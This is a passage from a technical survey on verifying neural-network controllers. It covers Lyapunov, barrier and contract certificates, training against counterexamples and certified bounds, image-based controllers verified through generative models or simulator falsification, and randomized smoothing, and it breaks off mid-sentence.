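As in other checks with an adversary, w is one more input for the attack to search over and the verifier to bound. This check covers all time with only two inputs, x and w, whereas the 20-step trajectory check needs 21.

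If the disturbance shrinks near the target, the loop can still converge. With |w| ≤ 0.4|x|, the next state has magnitude at most 0.9|x|, so V decreases for every allowed w. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) studies disturbance limits that depend on the state in this way. According to the paper, requiring decrease under every allowed disturbance makes training and verification significantly more demanding.

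Unknown parts of the plant can be handled in the same way. Junnarkar and colleagues certified a pendulum whose motor torque may differ from the command by up to 25%, with an error that can change at every step. They wrote the error as 0.25 · s · command and added s, which ranges from −1 to 1, as an input. The certified area was 8.1, about ten times the area from a method based only on quadratic constraints, but verification took 96 minutes, compared with a few seconds for that method.

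A related property, contraction, requires the distance between any two trajectories to shrink by a fixed factor at each step. Li and colleagues verify it in a similar way, with the gap between two neighbouring states as the extra input.

### The contract approach

To check Lyapunov and barrier conditions, a verifier must bound the plant, the network and the certificate together. Another approach removes the plant from the verifier's task. First, someone proves that the system stays safe forever if the controller always picks a permitted action, whichever one it picks. Then a verifier proves that the network always picks a permitted action.

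Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the idea with a deliberately simple car. Its position p must stay positive, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The rule permits any v with p + Tv > 0. Under this rule the car cannot reach zero before the controller acts again, so p > 0 is an invariant. The network must then satisfy

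if p > 0, then p + T · v(p) > 0,

where v(p) is the network's output. This inequality contains no equation of motion. KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, checks the proof about the car.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proves that this inference is valid in general and applies it to cruise control behind a car driving at constant speed. The invariant is that the gap p is positive and v² ≤ 2Bp, where v is the relative speed and B is the maximum braking deceleration, which means that full braking can still prevent a collision. The rule always permits full braking, and it permits any other action only if the invariant will still hold when the controller next acts.

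The inequalities contain squares and products, which most network verifiers do not accept in a specification. Teuber and colleagues replace them with linear approximations and pass the result to the verifier nnenum. When nnenum reports a possible counterexample, an SMT solver can check the original inequality exactly in the surrounding region, because the ReLU network is linear there.

The first large cruise-control network, with 256 neurons, output forbidden actions on about 3% of its inputs, and some of them led to simulated crashes. After the network was trained further on those regions, the method proved it safe except at gaps below 0.08, where a backup controller could brake. The proof took 124 seconds and holds for a trip of any length. The reachability tool NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving on 0.009% of the same states, and three other reachability tools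 could not prove even that.

Teuber and colleagues also tested networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, each with six layers of 45 neurons. They reused a set of safe advisories that other researchers had proved correct. For an intruder in level flight, they proved two of the eight cases safe, each in under half an hour. The other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. The proofs do not cover the "clear of conflict" advisory. When the intruder was also climbing or descending, counterexamples appeared in the two cases that had been proved safe for level flight.

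A forbidden action does not always cause a crash, because the rule has to allow for the worst future behaviour of everything around the controller. Prebet and colleagues found 14,917 regions where a highway-driving network broke the rule. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes when the car in front drove normally and 3,593 when it braked hard.

The approach also finds failures that tests miss. Prebet and colleagues trained a second network and simulated it 1,000 times behind a braking car without a crash. Verification still found 11,059 regions where the network broke the rule, and simulations from those regions produced thousands of crashes. Teuber and colleagues trained a controller to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, but verification showed that it could choose unsafe actions in large parts of its input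 space. The failures required sequences of gusts that random wind almost never produces.

### What each route asks of the designer

| Route | What the designer supplies | What the verifier bounds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | V, a box B and a level ρ | One step of the plant and network, with V | The state stays in the set and settles at the target |
| Lyapunov function with disturbances | Also a limit on the disturbance and its effect on V | The same, with the disturbance as an input | The state stays in the set |
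| Barrier function | h, and a definition of "safe" | One step of the plant and network, with h | The state stays safe |
| Contract | A rule for permitted actions, an invariant and a proof | The network and the rule | The state stays safe |

A designer can learn V or h together with the controller, as the next section describes, and needs little insight into the plant beyond its equations. But the verifier has to handle all the state variables at once, and the largest system that Yang and colleagues verified had eight.

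The contract approach requires someone who understands the plant well enough to write a rule and prove it. Such rules already exist for cruise control and collision avoidance, but probably not for a new walking robot. The proof applies to any number of networks, so retraining means repeating only the check that the network obeys the rule. The network can still pursue goals such as comfort or fuel economy within the actions the rule permits.

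Those softer goals have no natural certificate. Braking as rarely as possible, for example, is defined by comparison with all other controllers, which an inequality about one step can't express. Junnarkar and colleagues come closest with a condition that bounds the total deviation from the target by the total size of the disturbances, but this works only for quantities that add up over time.

Deadlines are also hard to express as one-step conditions. The decrease rate κ does imply a deadline. In the one-dimensional loop, V falls to a quarter of its value at each step, so a state that starts at 1 is within 0.01 of the target after seven steps. For most loops, however, κ reflects the slowest state in the set, and the deadline it implies is much too late for the others. Requirements that nest time limits, like the one on the gap between the last two of five cars, have no standard one-step form.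 *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* leaves for future work even the simpler requirement of reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. For such requirements, designers can still use reachable sets over a fixed time.

Every approach also needs a formula for what the controller senses. Yang and colleagues could write one for lidar, because the length of each ray follows from the quadrotor's height and tilt. No comparable formula gives the image a car's camera records from the car's position.

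## Learning a controller and its proof from counterexamples

Most plants have no known Lyapunov or barrier function, so a designer has to find one together with the controller. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a learner proposes a controller and a Lyapunov function V, and a search looks for a state where the pair violates the Lyapunov conditions. The learner adjusts both until the conditions hold at that state, and the search starts again. The loop ends when the search finds no violation. This proves that the conditions hold if the search used a sound verifier, but if it used an adversarial attack, a verifier still has to check the pair.

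The plant x' = 1.5x + u from the previous section, whose motor is limited to commands between −0.5 and 0.5, gives a short example. Let V = x², and suppose V must fall by at least 19% at every step from any state with |x| ≤ 0.8, which means |x'| ≤ 0.9|x|. If the learner starts with u = −0.2x, the worst violation is at x = 0.8, where the next state is 1.04 instead of at most 0.72. Correcting it takes a command of −0.48, so the learner changes the controller to u = −0.6x. The next state is now 0.9x everywhere in the set, so the loop ends after one correction.

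One correction is enough because the controller has a single weight, so changing the command at one state changes it at every other state. A neural network can fit the same counterexample with a narrow spike and leave the neighbouring states uncorrected. If each correction repaired only an interval of width 0.02, the loop would need at least 80 rounds to cover the set from −0.8 to 0.8. With six state variables, and the same range and repair width for each, it would need about 260 billion rounds.

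### Exact solvers inside the loop

Control engineers had already used such loops to find polynomial Lyapunov functions. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) replaced the polynomial with a small neural network but kept the controllers linear. The learner reduces the average violation of the Lyapunov conditions over a set of sampled states. The SMT solver dReal then searches for a state that satisfies the negation of those conditions.

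dReal can be wrong in only one direction. If it reports that no such state exists, none does. If it returns a state, that state may satisfy only a slightly loosened version of the formula. Such a false counterexample does no harm, because the learner computes the violation at each state itself, and a state without a violation adds nothing to the loss.

For a pendulum, the loop produced a Lyapunov function that dReal proved valid up to a distance of 6 from the target, except in a ball of radius 0.2 around the target. Across their examples, Chang and colleagues obtained regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard linear controller that engineers design from the plant's behaviour close to its target.

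The solver's running time grew quickly with the number of state variables. dReal took about 760 times as long for a two-link robot with four state variables as for the pendulum with two. For that robot and for a model of a landing aircraft with six variables, Chang and colleagues also had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so those two results do not prove the original conditions. Yang and colleagues mention reports of errors and reproducibility problems when the method is used with more than two variables. SMT solvers are still used for small plants. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses dReal to certify a neural controller that levitates an iron ball, a plant with three state variables.

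In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), Dai, Landry and colleagues trained a network controller and a network Lyapunov function together. To their knowledge, they were the first to do this with a proof. They used only leaky ReLUs, which are ReLUs with a small slope on the negative side, so that a mixed-integer solver could check the Lyapunov conditions exactly. The solver returns the state with the largest violation and other counterexamples it finds along the way. The plant model also has to be piecewise linear, so they first fitted another network to the plant's equations.

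They compared two ways of learning from the solver's output. One adds every counterexample to a growing training set, as CEGIS usually does. The other, which keeps no training set, takes the single worst state, computes how the violation there changes with the weights, makes one gradient step and calls the solver again. The table gives the average running times.

| Plant | State variables | Growing training set | Worst state only |
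|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | No result after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

Training with the growing set worked well on the pendulum, where a few states represent the whole box. On the quadrotor with six variables, the loss fluctuated wildly between rounds, and two of the ten runs timed out after six hours. The reported average excludes those two runs. Dai and colleagues suspect that the networks overfitted the stored counterexamples and developed large violations elsewhere, like the spikes in the example. They do not yet regard the comparison as conclusive, and the figures for the largest plant come from only three runs.

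The quadrotor has twelve state variables, more than any system in the later studies in this section, but the proof covers the fitted plant, not the physical equations. The mean squared error of the fit was about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times larger than for the smaller plants, and a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. In simulations with the original equations, V sometimes rose, which the proof rules out for the fitted plant, but the quadrotor still reached its target every time.

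Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, kept the mixed-integer proof but used faster, gradient-based checks during training. Yang and colleagues later found that the verification code had skipped part of the box for one plant, a vertical-takeoff aircraft with six state variables. Once they corrected the code, the training no longer worked on that plant.

### Gradient attacks during training and one proof at the end

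Yang and colleagues removed exact solvers from training altogether. PGD finds all the counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN checks the finished controller. Their loss follows the condition from the previous section, which requires V to fall only inside the certified set S, where V(x) < ρ. Let

D(x) = V(x') − (1 − κ)V(x),

which is positive when V falls too slowly, and let H(x') be the total distance by which the next state overshoots the sides of the box B. The violation at x is

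L(x) = ReLU(min(ReLU(D(x)) + c₀H(x'), ρ − V(x))),

where the constant c₀ sets the relative weight of the two requirements. Outside S, ρ − V(x) is zero or negative, so the loss is zero whatever the controller does there. Inside S, it is zero only if V falls fast enough and the next state stays in the box.

Training on this loss alone can make S too small to be useful. In the weak motor example, with the controller u = −x capped at ±0.5, V = px² and ρ fixed at 1, S consists of the states with |x| < 1/√p. V falls fast enough only for |x| up to 0.83, so the loss is zero everywhere once p reaches 1.44. The loss is still zero at p = 1,000,000, where S contains only the states with |x| < 0.001.

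To prevent this, Yang and colleagues choose some states x_c that S should contain and add the term

Σ ReLU(V(x_c)/ρ − 1),

which is positive whenever a chosen state lies outside S. With one such state at 0.8, the term is zero only for p up to 1.56. Any p between 1.44 and 1.56 satisfies both terms, and S then extends to somewhere between 0.80 and 0.83. With the chosen state at 0.9, the terms conflict, because the new one requires p to be at most 1.23.

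The full loss has two more parts. A penalty on the size of the weights keeps the networks from becoming steep, which makes the later proof easier. For controllers that estimate the state from sensor readings, another term penalises estimation errors, because training easily diverged without it. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run PGD on the faces of the box to find the lowest value of V there, and set ρ to that value times a factor γ greater than 1.
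2. Run PGD from random states in the box to find states with a high L.
3. Add these states to the stored counterexamples.
4. Lower the full loss on the stored counterexamples by gradient descent.

The factor γ lets S touch the faces of the box over whole patches rather than at a single point. The box starts small and grows during training.

Training on counterexamples worked only with the new condition. With the older condition, which requires V to fall over the whole box, PGD always found violations on both the six-variable quadrotor and the eight-variable lidar quadrotor. That requirement was impossible to meet, so adding more counterexamples could not help. With the new condition, training soon reached a point where PGD found no more violations.

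When Shi and colleagues reran the released code, training took 8.1 minutes on the quadrotor with six variables and 7.5 minutes on the one with lidar. The proofs had taken about 8 times as long for the first and about 71 times as long for the second.

### Certified bounds in the training loss

As with image classifiers, a network on which PGD finds no violations can still be slow to verify. To address this, Shi and colleagues extended certified training from image classifiers to Lyapunov functions. Their method, CT-BaB (certified training with branch-and-bound), trains the network to lower a proven upper bound on the violation over boxes of states.

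A classifier is trained on a small box around each image, but the Lyapunov condition must hold on all of B, and bounds over a region that large are extremely loose. CT-BaB therefore cuts B into pieces and trains on all of them. The one-weight loop x' = (1 − 0.5k)x from the section on training shows why cutting helps. Interval bounds over the whole box drove k to 0, but if the learner cuts the box into four pieces of width 0.5, the largest interval bound on |x'| over the pieces is lowest at k = 2, which is also the best controller.

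For each piece, the loss is

ReLU(ḡ + ε) + λ · ReLU(g(x_adv) + ε),

where g measures the violation much as L does, ḡ is a certified upper bound on g over the piece, x_adv is the worst state that PGD finds there, and ε is a small margin. The PGD term is there to remove most real counterexamples quickly, so that the bounds only have to make the result provable. Shi and colleagues set λ to 0.0001, so the bound dominates. For classifiers with small perturbations, the best mixtures were the other way round and gave the bound a weight of 0.01 or less. The difference probably comes from splitting. A few state variables are easy to cut into small pieces with tight bounds, and thousands of pixels are not.

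CT-BaB also has a term that keeps S from shrinking, but it samples random states from the box instead of needing chosen ones. If too few of these samples lie in S, the term penalises those where V is too high.

After every pass through the data, CT-BaB cuts each unproved piece in half along whichever coordinate gives the lowest loss. On the lidar quadrotor, the number of pieces grew from 44,032 to 20.4 million, and by the end of training the bounds proved the condition on 94% of them. Shi and colleagues then loaded these pieces into α,β-CROWN. The verifier examined another 2.7 billion boxes to settle the remaining pieces, about 2,200 for each, which took 0.8 hours. When α,β-CROWN started from the whole box instead, it had not finished after 12 hours.

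In the table, "PGD only" is the method of Yang and colleagues. The last column compares the volumes of the certified sets.

| Plant | State variables | PGD only: training, then proof | CT-BaB: training, then proof | Growth of the certified set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 min, 33 s | 1.7 min, 1.8 s | 2.1 times |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 12.4 min, 39 s | 3.3 min, 3.0 s | 1.1 times |
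| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 7.3 min, 94 s | 11.8 min, 5.3 s | 2.0 times |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 8.1 min, 1.1 h | 1.5 h, 49 s | 16 times |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 7.5 min, 8.9 h | 2.0 h, 0.8 h | 164 times |

On the quadrotor with six variables, CT-BaB mostly shifted time from verification to training. The total time for both rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours, but the certified set was much larger. On the lidar quadrotor, the total fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours. CT-BaB also trained a controller for the aircraft on which the corrected method of Wu and colleagues had failed, and α,β-CROWN verified it in 16 seconds.

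### The share of the box that the proofs cover

The set that Yang and colleagues had certified was tiny, so a set 164 times larger is not necessarily large. The next table gives each certified volume as a fraction of the volume of the box that Shi and colleagues examined. For comparison, the last column gives the fraction of a box filled by an ellipsoid that just touches every face.

| Plant | State variables | PGD only | CT-BaB | Ellipsoid touching every face |
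|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 41% | 88% | 79% |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 27% | 52% | 31% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 8.4% | 31% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 0.06% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 0.0007% | 0.11% | 1.6% |

The decline is partly geometric. V is quadratic for the cart-pole and both quadrotors, so S is an ellipsoid, cut off where it extends beyond the box. Even a large ellipsoid fills little of an eight-dimensional box. The decline looks milder when measured along each axis. In each dimension, a box with the same volume as S would be 94% as wide as the original in the two-dimensional case, where S fills 88%, and 43% as wide in the eight-dimensional case, where S fills 0.11%.

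Geometry explains only part of this, because the two plants with four variables differ by a factor of six. Shi and colleagues also aimed for larger sets. On the quadrotors, the term that enlarges S stayed active until S contained 10% of the sampled states, but the certified sets fell short of that target by factors of about 10 and 90.

These shares do not measure how much of the true region of attraction the proofs cover, because its size is unknown. The box may contain states from which no controller could recover, and the true region may extend beyond the box. Simulations suggest that the true region can be far larger than the certified set. Dai and colleagues simulated their planar quadrotor from 10,000 random states in a box of similar volume, with the tilt limited to 90 degrees. Their network controller reached the target in 9,996 runs, and an LQR controller did so in 8,078. However,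 Shi and colleagues certified a different controller, and a simulated run that converges does not prove that runs from nearby states will converge.

### Disturbances and inexact motors

The conditions so far assume exact plant equations and no disturbances. Junnarkar and colleagues also train with PGD and then verify with α,β-CROWN, but their attack searches over disturbances and modelling errors as well as states. They tested the method on the two pendulums from the previous section, one with a disturbance of up to 10% of the maximum torque and one with a motor that does not follow its commands exactly.

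Training starts from a controller and a quadratic V from an older method, which describes every nonlinearity by quadratic constraints and solves the resulting matrix inequalities. The new V is this quadratic multiplied by a factor that a network computes. In the disturbance experiment, the factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5, so V remains positive everywhere except at the target.

The loss is computed on random samples and a stored set of the worst states found by PGD, since random samples alone could miss thin regions of violation. It also includes a term that pulls states around the edge of the original certified set into the new one. When PGD has found no violations for several passes, the method simulates runs from outside the current box and enlarges the box to include the runs that converge. Training ends when the box stops growing.

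The table gives the certified area in the plane of angle and velocity, in rad²/s, and the total computing time after each stage.

| Stage | Disturbance | Inexact motor |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities only | 0.16 in 2 s | 0.80 in 2 s |
| Same controller and V, checked by α,β-CROWN | 8.2 in 9 min | 6.0 in 21 min |
| V trained, controller unchanged | 10.8 in 36 min | 7.1 in 106 min |
| V and controller trained | 12.5 in 32 min | 8.1 in 115 min |

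The headline 78-fold improvement is the ratio of 12.5 to 0.16. Replacing the verifier gives a 51-fold improvement before any training, and training both V and the controller gives a further 1.5-fold improvement. For the inexact motor, the two factors are 7.6 and 1.35. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for checking the plant's equations directly than for adversarial training.

The controller is guaranteed to keep the state inside the certified set under disturbances, and to keep the total squared deviation from the target to at most 10,000 times the total squared disturbance, plus a constant that depends on the starting state. The bound on deviation is weak. Under a constant disturbance at the limit of 0.075 newton metres, it allows a root-mean-square deviation of 7.5 in radians and radians per second combined, although a pendulum hanging straight down is only 3.1 radians from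 its target.

The problem is also small, with two variables for the pendulum and two for the controller's internal memory. Proofs at this size took up to 99 minutes, so a quadrotor with an inexact motor would probably be much harder to verify.

### When the loop ends

CEGIS may never stop, but the number of rounds can be bounded in a simpler case, where the controller is fixed and V is a weighted sum of fixed functions. Each counterexample then gives a linear inequality in the weights, which cuts away part of the space of possible weights. A classical result in geometry shows that if the learner always proposes the centre of gravity of the remaining space, every counterexample removes at least about 37% of its volume. After 31 rounds, less than a millionth is left. If the valid weights fill more than a millionth of the starting space, the loop must have found some of them by then. *Learning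 Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020) draws on cutting-plane methods from convex optimisation, which make cuts of this kind.

The argument fails for neural networks. Their weights do not enter the conditions linearly, so a counterexample may exclude only a small part of the possible weights, and gradient descent may fail to fit even the stored counterexamples. In practice, designers use a stopping rule. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), which trains controllers for plants with varying parameters, ends its first stage when fewer than 1% of searches find a counterexample and the stored set has not grown for 100 rounds. Such a rule does not guarantee the controller's behaviour, which must be proved afterwards. If that proof fails, the designer can train further, as Shi and colleagues suggest, but this may not help if the plant has too many variables.

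The same loop can train barrier functions. With the discrete-time condition from the previous section, the violation at x is

ReLU(min((1 − α)h(x) − h(x'), h(x))),

which is zero wherever h is negative. The loss also needs a term that makes h negative on the unsafe states, and one that keeps the safe set large, because a function that is negative everywhere has no violations and certifies nothing. Dai and colleagues expected their method to extend to barrier functions. Researchers have since applied both kinds of training to them. Shakhesi and colleagues use counterexamples, and a 2024 method by Xinyu Wang and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues cite, runs a branch-and-bound verifier inside the training loop.

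### Whether cheap counterexamples are enough

Yang and colleagues conclude that PGD counterexamples are enough to guide training and that the verifier needs to run only afterwards. The evidence supports this conclusion for plants with two to four state variables. Their proofs took at most 94 seconds, so tighter bounds could not save much time. In the disturbance experiment of Junnarkar and colleagues, the area that PGD could not break and the certified area were both 8.2 before training. The small gap mentioned in the previous section appeared only after training. The trained V is a more complicated function, and its looser bounds probably explain the gap.

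With six or more variables, the proof takes longer than the training, and putting bounds into the loss is worthwhile. The comparison between the two methods does not isolate the effect of the bounds, because CT-BaB also has a different term for enlarging the set and passes its pieces to the verifier. Passing the pieces alone shortened the proof for the six-variable quadrotor from 144 to 49 seconds. Even without this, the proof was 27 times faster than for the controller trained on PGD alone, and the certified set was 16 times larger, so the network itself had become easier to verify. Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CT-BaB, report only a fivefold speed-up on this quadrotor.

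On the lidar quadrotor, the verifier also timed out on the controller trained with bounds when verification started from scratch. This shows that tighter bounds are not sufficient at this size and that the verifier also needs the record of where training had to split. The timeout does not show that the network was harder to verify, because its certified set is 164 times larger than the one that took 8.9 hours to verify.

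Neither way of training weakens the final guarantee, because α,β-CROWN checks the finished controller. A poor set of counterexamples lengthens training or leaves a smaller certified set, but it cannot produce a false proof. Both methods have also been used only with small controllers, a limit that can't be seen from the number of state variables. Shi and colleagues trained controllers with only eight neurons in each hidden layer, copying these sizes from Yang and colleagues.

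## Controllers too large to verify directly

A controller that takes camera images as input has thousands of inputs and often millions or billions of weights, unlike the small controllers in the previous section. No verifier can bound its output over every image it might receive. Engineers can instead verify it together with a second network that generates the images, attack it in a simulator, or measure its reliability on random runs and bound the error of that measurement.

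### What a box of pixels leaves out

The template F ≥ 0 needs a box of inputs. An engineer can easily give ranges for an aircraft's position and heading on a runway, but no formula describes the set of images that show a runway. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017, *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*), and almost all of them look like static.

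Researchers who verify image classifiers avoid the question by putting a small box around each test photograph. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues object that pixel noise does not capture changes such as different lighting or skid marks. A cloud that darkens a white pixel by 10% changes it by about 25 of 255 brightness levels, while the CIFAR-10 boxes in the section on training allowed changes of two or eight levels. Most points in such a box are also speckled images that no camera would record.

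Network size is the other obstacle to direct verification. The largest network in the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues report on was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, and some of its specifications let only a single pixel change. One benchmark used two image-classifying transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each, because its designers had cut layers and attention heads to make them easier to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN left many properties of such transformers unproved in 2026. The competition's larger transformers were part of networks that generate an image and then estimate a distance from it. Those networks had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

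Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into commands, use much larger transformers. OpenVLA, an open model for robot arms, has about seven billion parameters, and NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1 has about ten billion. Both are at least 50 times as large as VGGNet16 and roughly 100,000 times as large as the two image-classifying transformers.

### A generator in place of the camera

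Katz and colleagues studied a small aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. A network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ from the image, and the steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. Even when the image is reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, the network has 128 inputs, and halving the range of each input once would produce 2¹²⁸ boxes.

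They replaced the camera with the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator draws images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. This generator takes p, θ and two latent variables, free numbers that account for everything else in the image, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs, in which the image is an intermediate layer.

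The verification then works as it does for a small controller. Katz and colleagues divided the ranges of p and θ into 128 intervals each, giving 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to bound the steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent values, then used the plant's equations to compute which cells the aircraft could reach next. The aircraft provably stays on the runway from most starting positions with a small heading error. If it starts within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading, it reaches a narrow region around the centreline within 16 seconds and never leaves it.

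This proof covers only images that the generator can draw. To measure how well those images match the camera's, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the generated image closest to each of the 10,000 training images. The check showed that one generator drew only the gaps between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered any image that shows a dash. The check compares the generator only with its training data, which were simulated images of a single 200-metre stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather conditions and times of day to future work.

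### Errors from rounding to cells

This method rounds the reachable states to whole cells after every step, and the rounding errors accumulate. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced these errors by including the plant's equations in the function that the verifier bounds, which preserves the link between state and command, and by bounding several steps together before rounding. The region where the aircraft settles covers 661 cells with the original method, 383 with the plant included, and 240 when the verifier also bounds two steps together.

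They then tried a harder problem, in which a car must use images of 32 by 32 pixels to brake for a stopped vehicle. The controller acts 20 times a second. The state consists of distance and speed, divided into 10,000 cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. In simulations, the car crashed from starting points in 3,463 of the cells.

Taking one step at a time, the method could not prove any cell safe, even one in which the car was almost at rest 60 metres from the obstacle. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but rounding lets the enclosure advance a whole cell each step, so the enclosure reaches the obstacle after about 100 steps. Taking three steps at a time proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided. With four or more steps, the combined network became too large to analyse in a practical time.

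A controller that makes fewer decisions a second is easier to verify because the car moves further between roundings. At 10 decisions a second, only 7.4% of the cells remained undecided, although simulations found crashes from slightly more cells than before. The same effect appears with the aircraft, for which ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, could verify 90% of cells with one decision a second, 76% with ten and none with 100.

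Their remedy treats control as continuous and replaces the network in each cell with a linear function plus an error margin. This raised the verified share to 83%, but the result depends on the margins being wide enough. α,β-CROWN and nnenum could not determine whether they were for about 80% of the cells.

### What the latent variables should mean

A generator can fail in two ways. If it cannot produce an image that the camera would record, the proof does not cover that image. If it produces images that the camera would never record, the verifier must cover those too, which loosens the bounds. The latent variables of a GAN make the second failure more likely, because they have no physical meaning and nobody knows how wide their ranges should be.

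Geng, Li and colleagues therefore removed the latent variables in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), so that their generator produces exactly one image for each state. They also trained it to produce images that lead the controller to the same command as the camera's images. On four simulated systems, the bounds on the safety margin were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a GAN. On three of the systems, simulated runs with the generator differed from runs with the simulated camera by at most 0.8% of the range of each state variable. On the fourth, a braking car, the difference was 4.5%. These differences were measured from 20 starting states per system and are not bounds. A generator with one image per state also cannot represent a change in the weather.

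In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) kept the latent variables but tied each one to a physical quantity, such as the lighting, so that a box of latent values corresponds to a stated range of conditions. Their generator for colour images of the braking scene has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the GAN that Cai and colleagues used, and it reproduces new images more accurately. In the proofs, the latent variables may change freely at every step, so the guarantee covers even light that flickers 20 times a second, which is more than most roads require.

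Their verification starts with an attack that simulates many random starting states and latent values for each cell. Only cells without a crash go on to the proof stage. On the greyscale braking problem, with the same GAN as Cai and colleagues, it settled all 10,000 cells. It found crashes starting in 3,464 of them and proved the other 6,536 safe. More than half of the proofs combined a forward bound on the first part of the run with a backward calculation of the states from which a collision is still possible. The whole analysis took 1,043 GPU-hours, almost all of it on the cells that had been undecided.

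On the colour version, the procedure settled 82% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours, and nearly all of the rest had yet to be analysed. For this result, Akinwande and colleagues used a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters to estimate the distance from the image. The original benchmark uses an attention network with 1.73 million parameters, whose distance estimates are more than twice as accurate. The less accurate network is still easier to verify. In a test limited to ten GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and ten with the original. Akinwande and colleagues also state that no formal guarantee relates their generator to the camera it replaces.

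### Attacking the scene instead of the pixels

A simulator can produce images without a learned generator. An attack can search over a few scene parameters, such as the position of a car, the weather or the time of day, while the simulator renders each scene and runs the whole control loop. The attack needs no gradients or bounds, so it works for a network of any size.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit for this kind of search. It looks for scenes in which the system violates a requirement written in temporal logic, helps engineers analyse the failures, and adds new images to the training data. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applied the toolkit to an experimental Boeing taxiing system that also follows the centreline with a neural network. The search found conditions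 in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway entirely. The researchers sorted the failures into distinct cases and confirmed their causes with targeted tests. Retraining the network on the results removed several of the failure cases and improved the system overall.

This finding does not contradict the proof by Katz and colleagues, because the two groups tested different networks under different conditions. The choice of images matters because a proof over images from a single stretch of runway could not have revealed a failure that occurs only in other conditions.

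### Attacking only where an error matters

Drawing scenes and running a large network on them takes time, and most perception errors are harmless. Compositional falsification, the method of Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, first uses a simplified model of the loop to find out where an error could cause a violation:

1. Simulate the loop with perfect perception, and record the starting conditions from which it is safe.
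2. Simulate it with perception that is always wrong, and keep only those recorded conditions from which it now fails. These form the region of uncertainty.
3. Search for misclassified images among scenes that belong to this region.
4. Run the full system, with the real network, on the conditions that produced the errors.

The first two steps need no images. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and has a stopped vehicle ahead. It needs 25 metres to stop. If it starts closer than that, it crashes even with perfect perception, and if it starts more than 100 metres away, it cannot crash within five seconds even if it never brakes. The network therefore matters only for starting distances between 25 and 100 metres. The last step is necessary because failing to detect the vehicle at 60 metres is harmless if the network detects it before the distance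 falls to 25 metres.

For the search over images, Dreossi and colleagues varied a car's sideways position on a desert road, its distance and the brightness of the picture. They spread 1,000 samples evenly over these three parameters and tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3. AlexNet tended to miss cars between the two lanes, which suggests that its training data contained few such pictures. Inception-v3 made fewer mistakes, but one was an isolated miss surrounded by correct answers. This miss resembles the spike in the one-dimensional controller, and a different set of samples might not have included it.

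The two simplified models can miss the worst case. A loop that is safe both with perfect perception and with perception that is always wrong can become unstable when the perception switches between right and wrong answers. Steps 1 and 2 would then discard the dangerous conditions. A safer but slower version skips step 2 and searches every condition that is safe with perfect perception. Neither version can prove safety, as Dreossi and colleagues acknowledge.

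### Randomized smoothing

Statistical methods can give guarantees for large networks because they only need to run the network. Randomized smoothing runs it many times with random Gaussian noise added to the input and takes the most common answer. Averaging the output over the noise removes narrow failures. At x = 0.05, the spike controller outputs a command of 3.95, but its average command over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is about 0.11.

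Let p be the probability that the network gives a certain answer when the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate. An adversary then changes the input by a vector of Euclidean length at most B. The probability of the same answer is still at least

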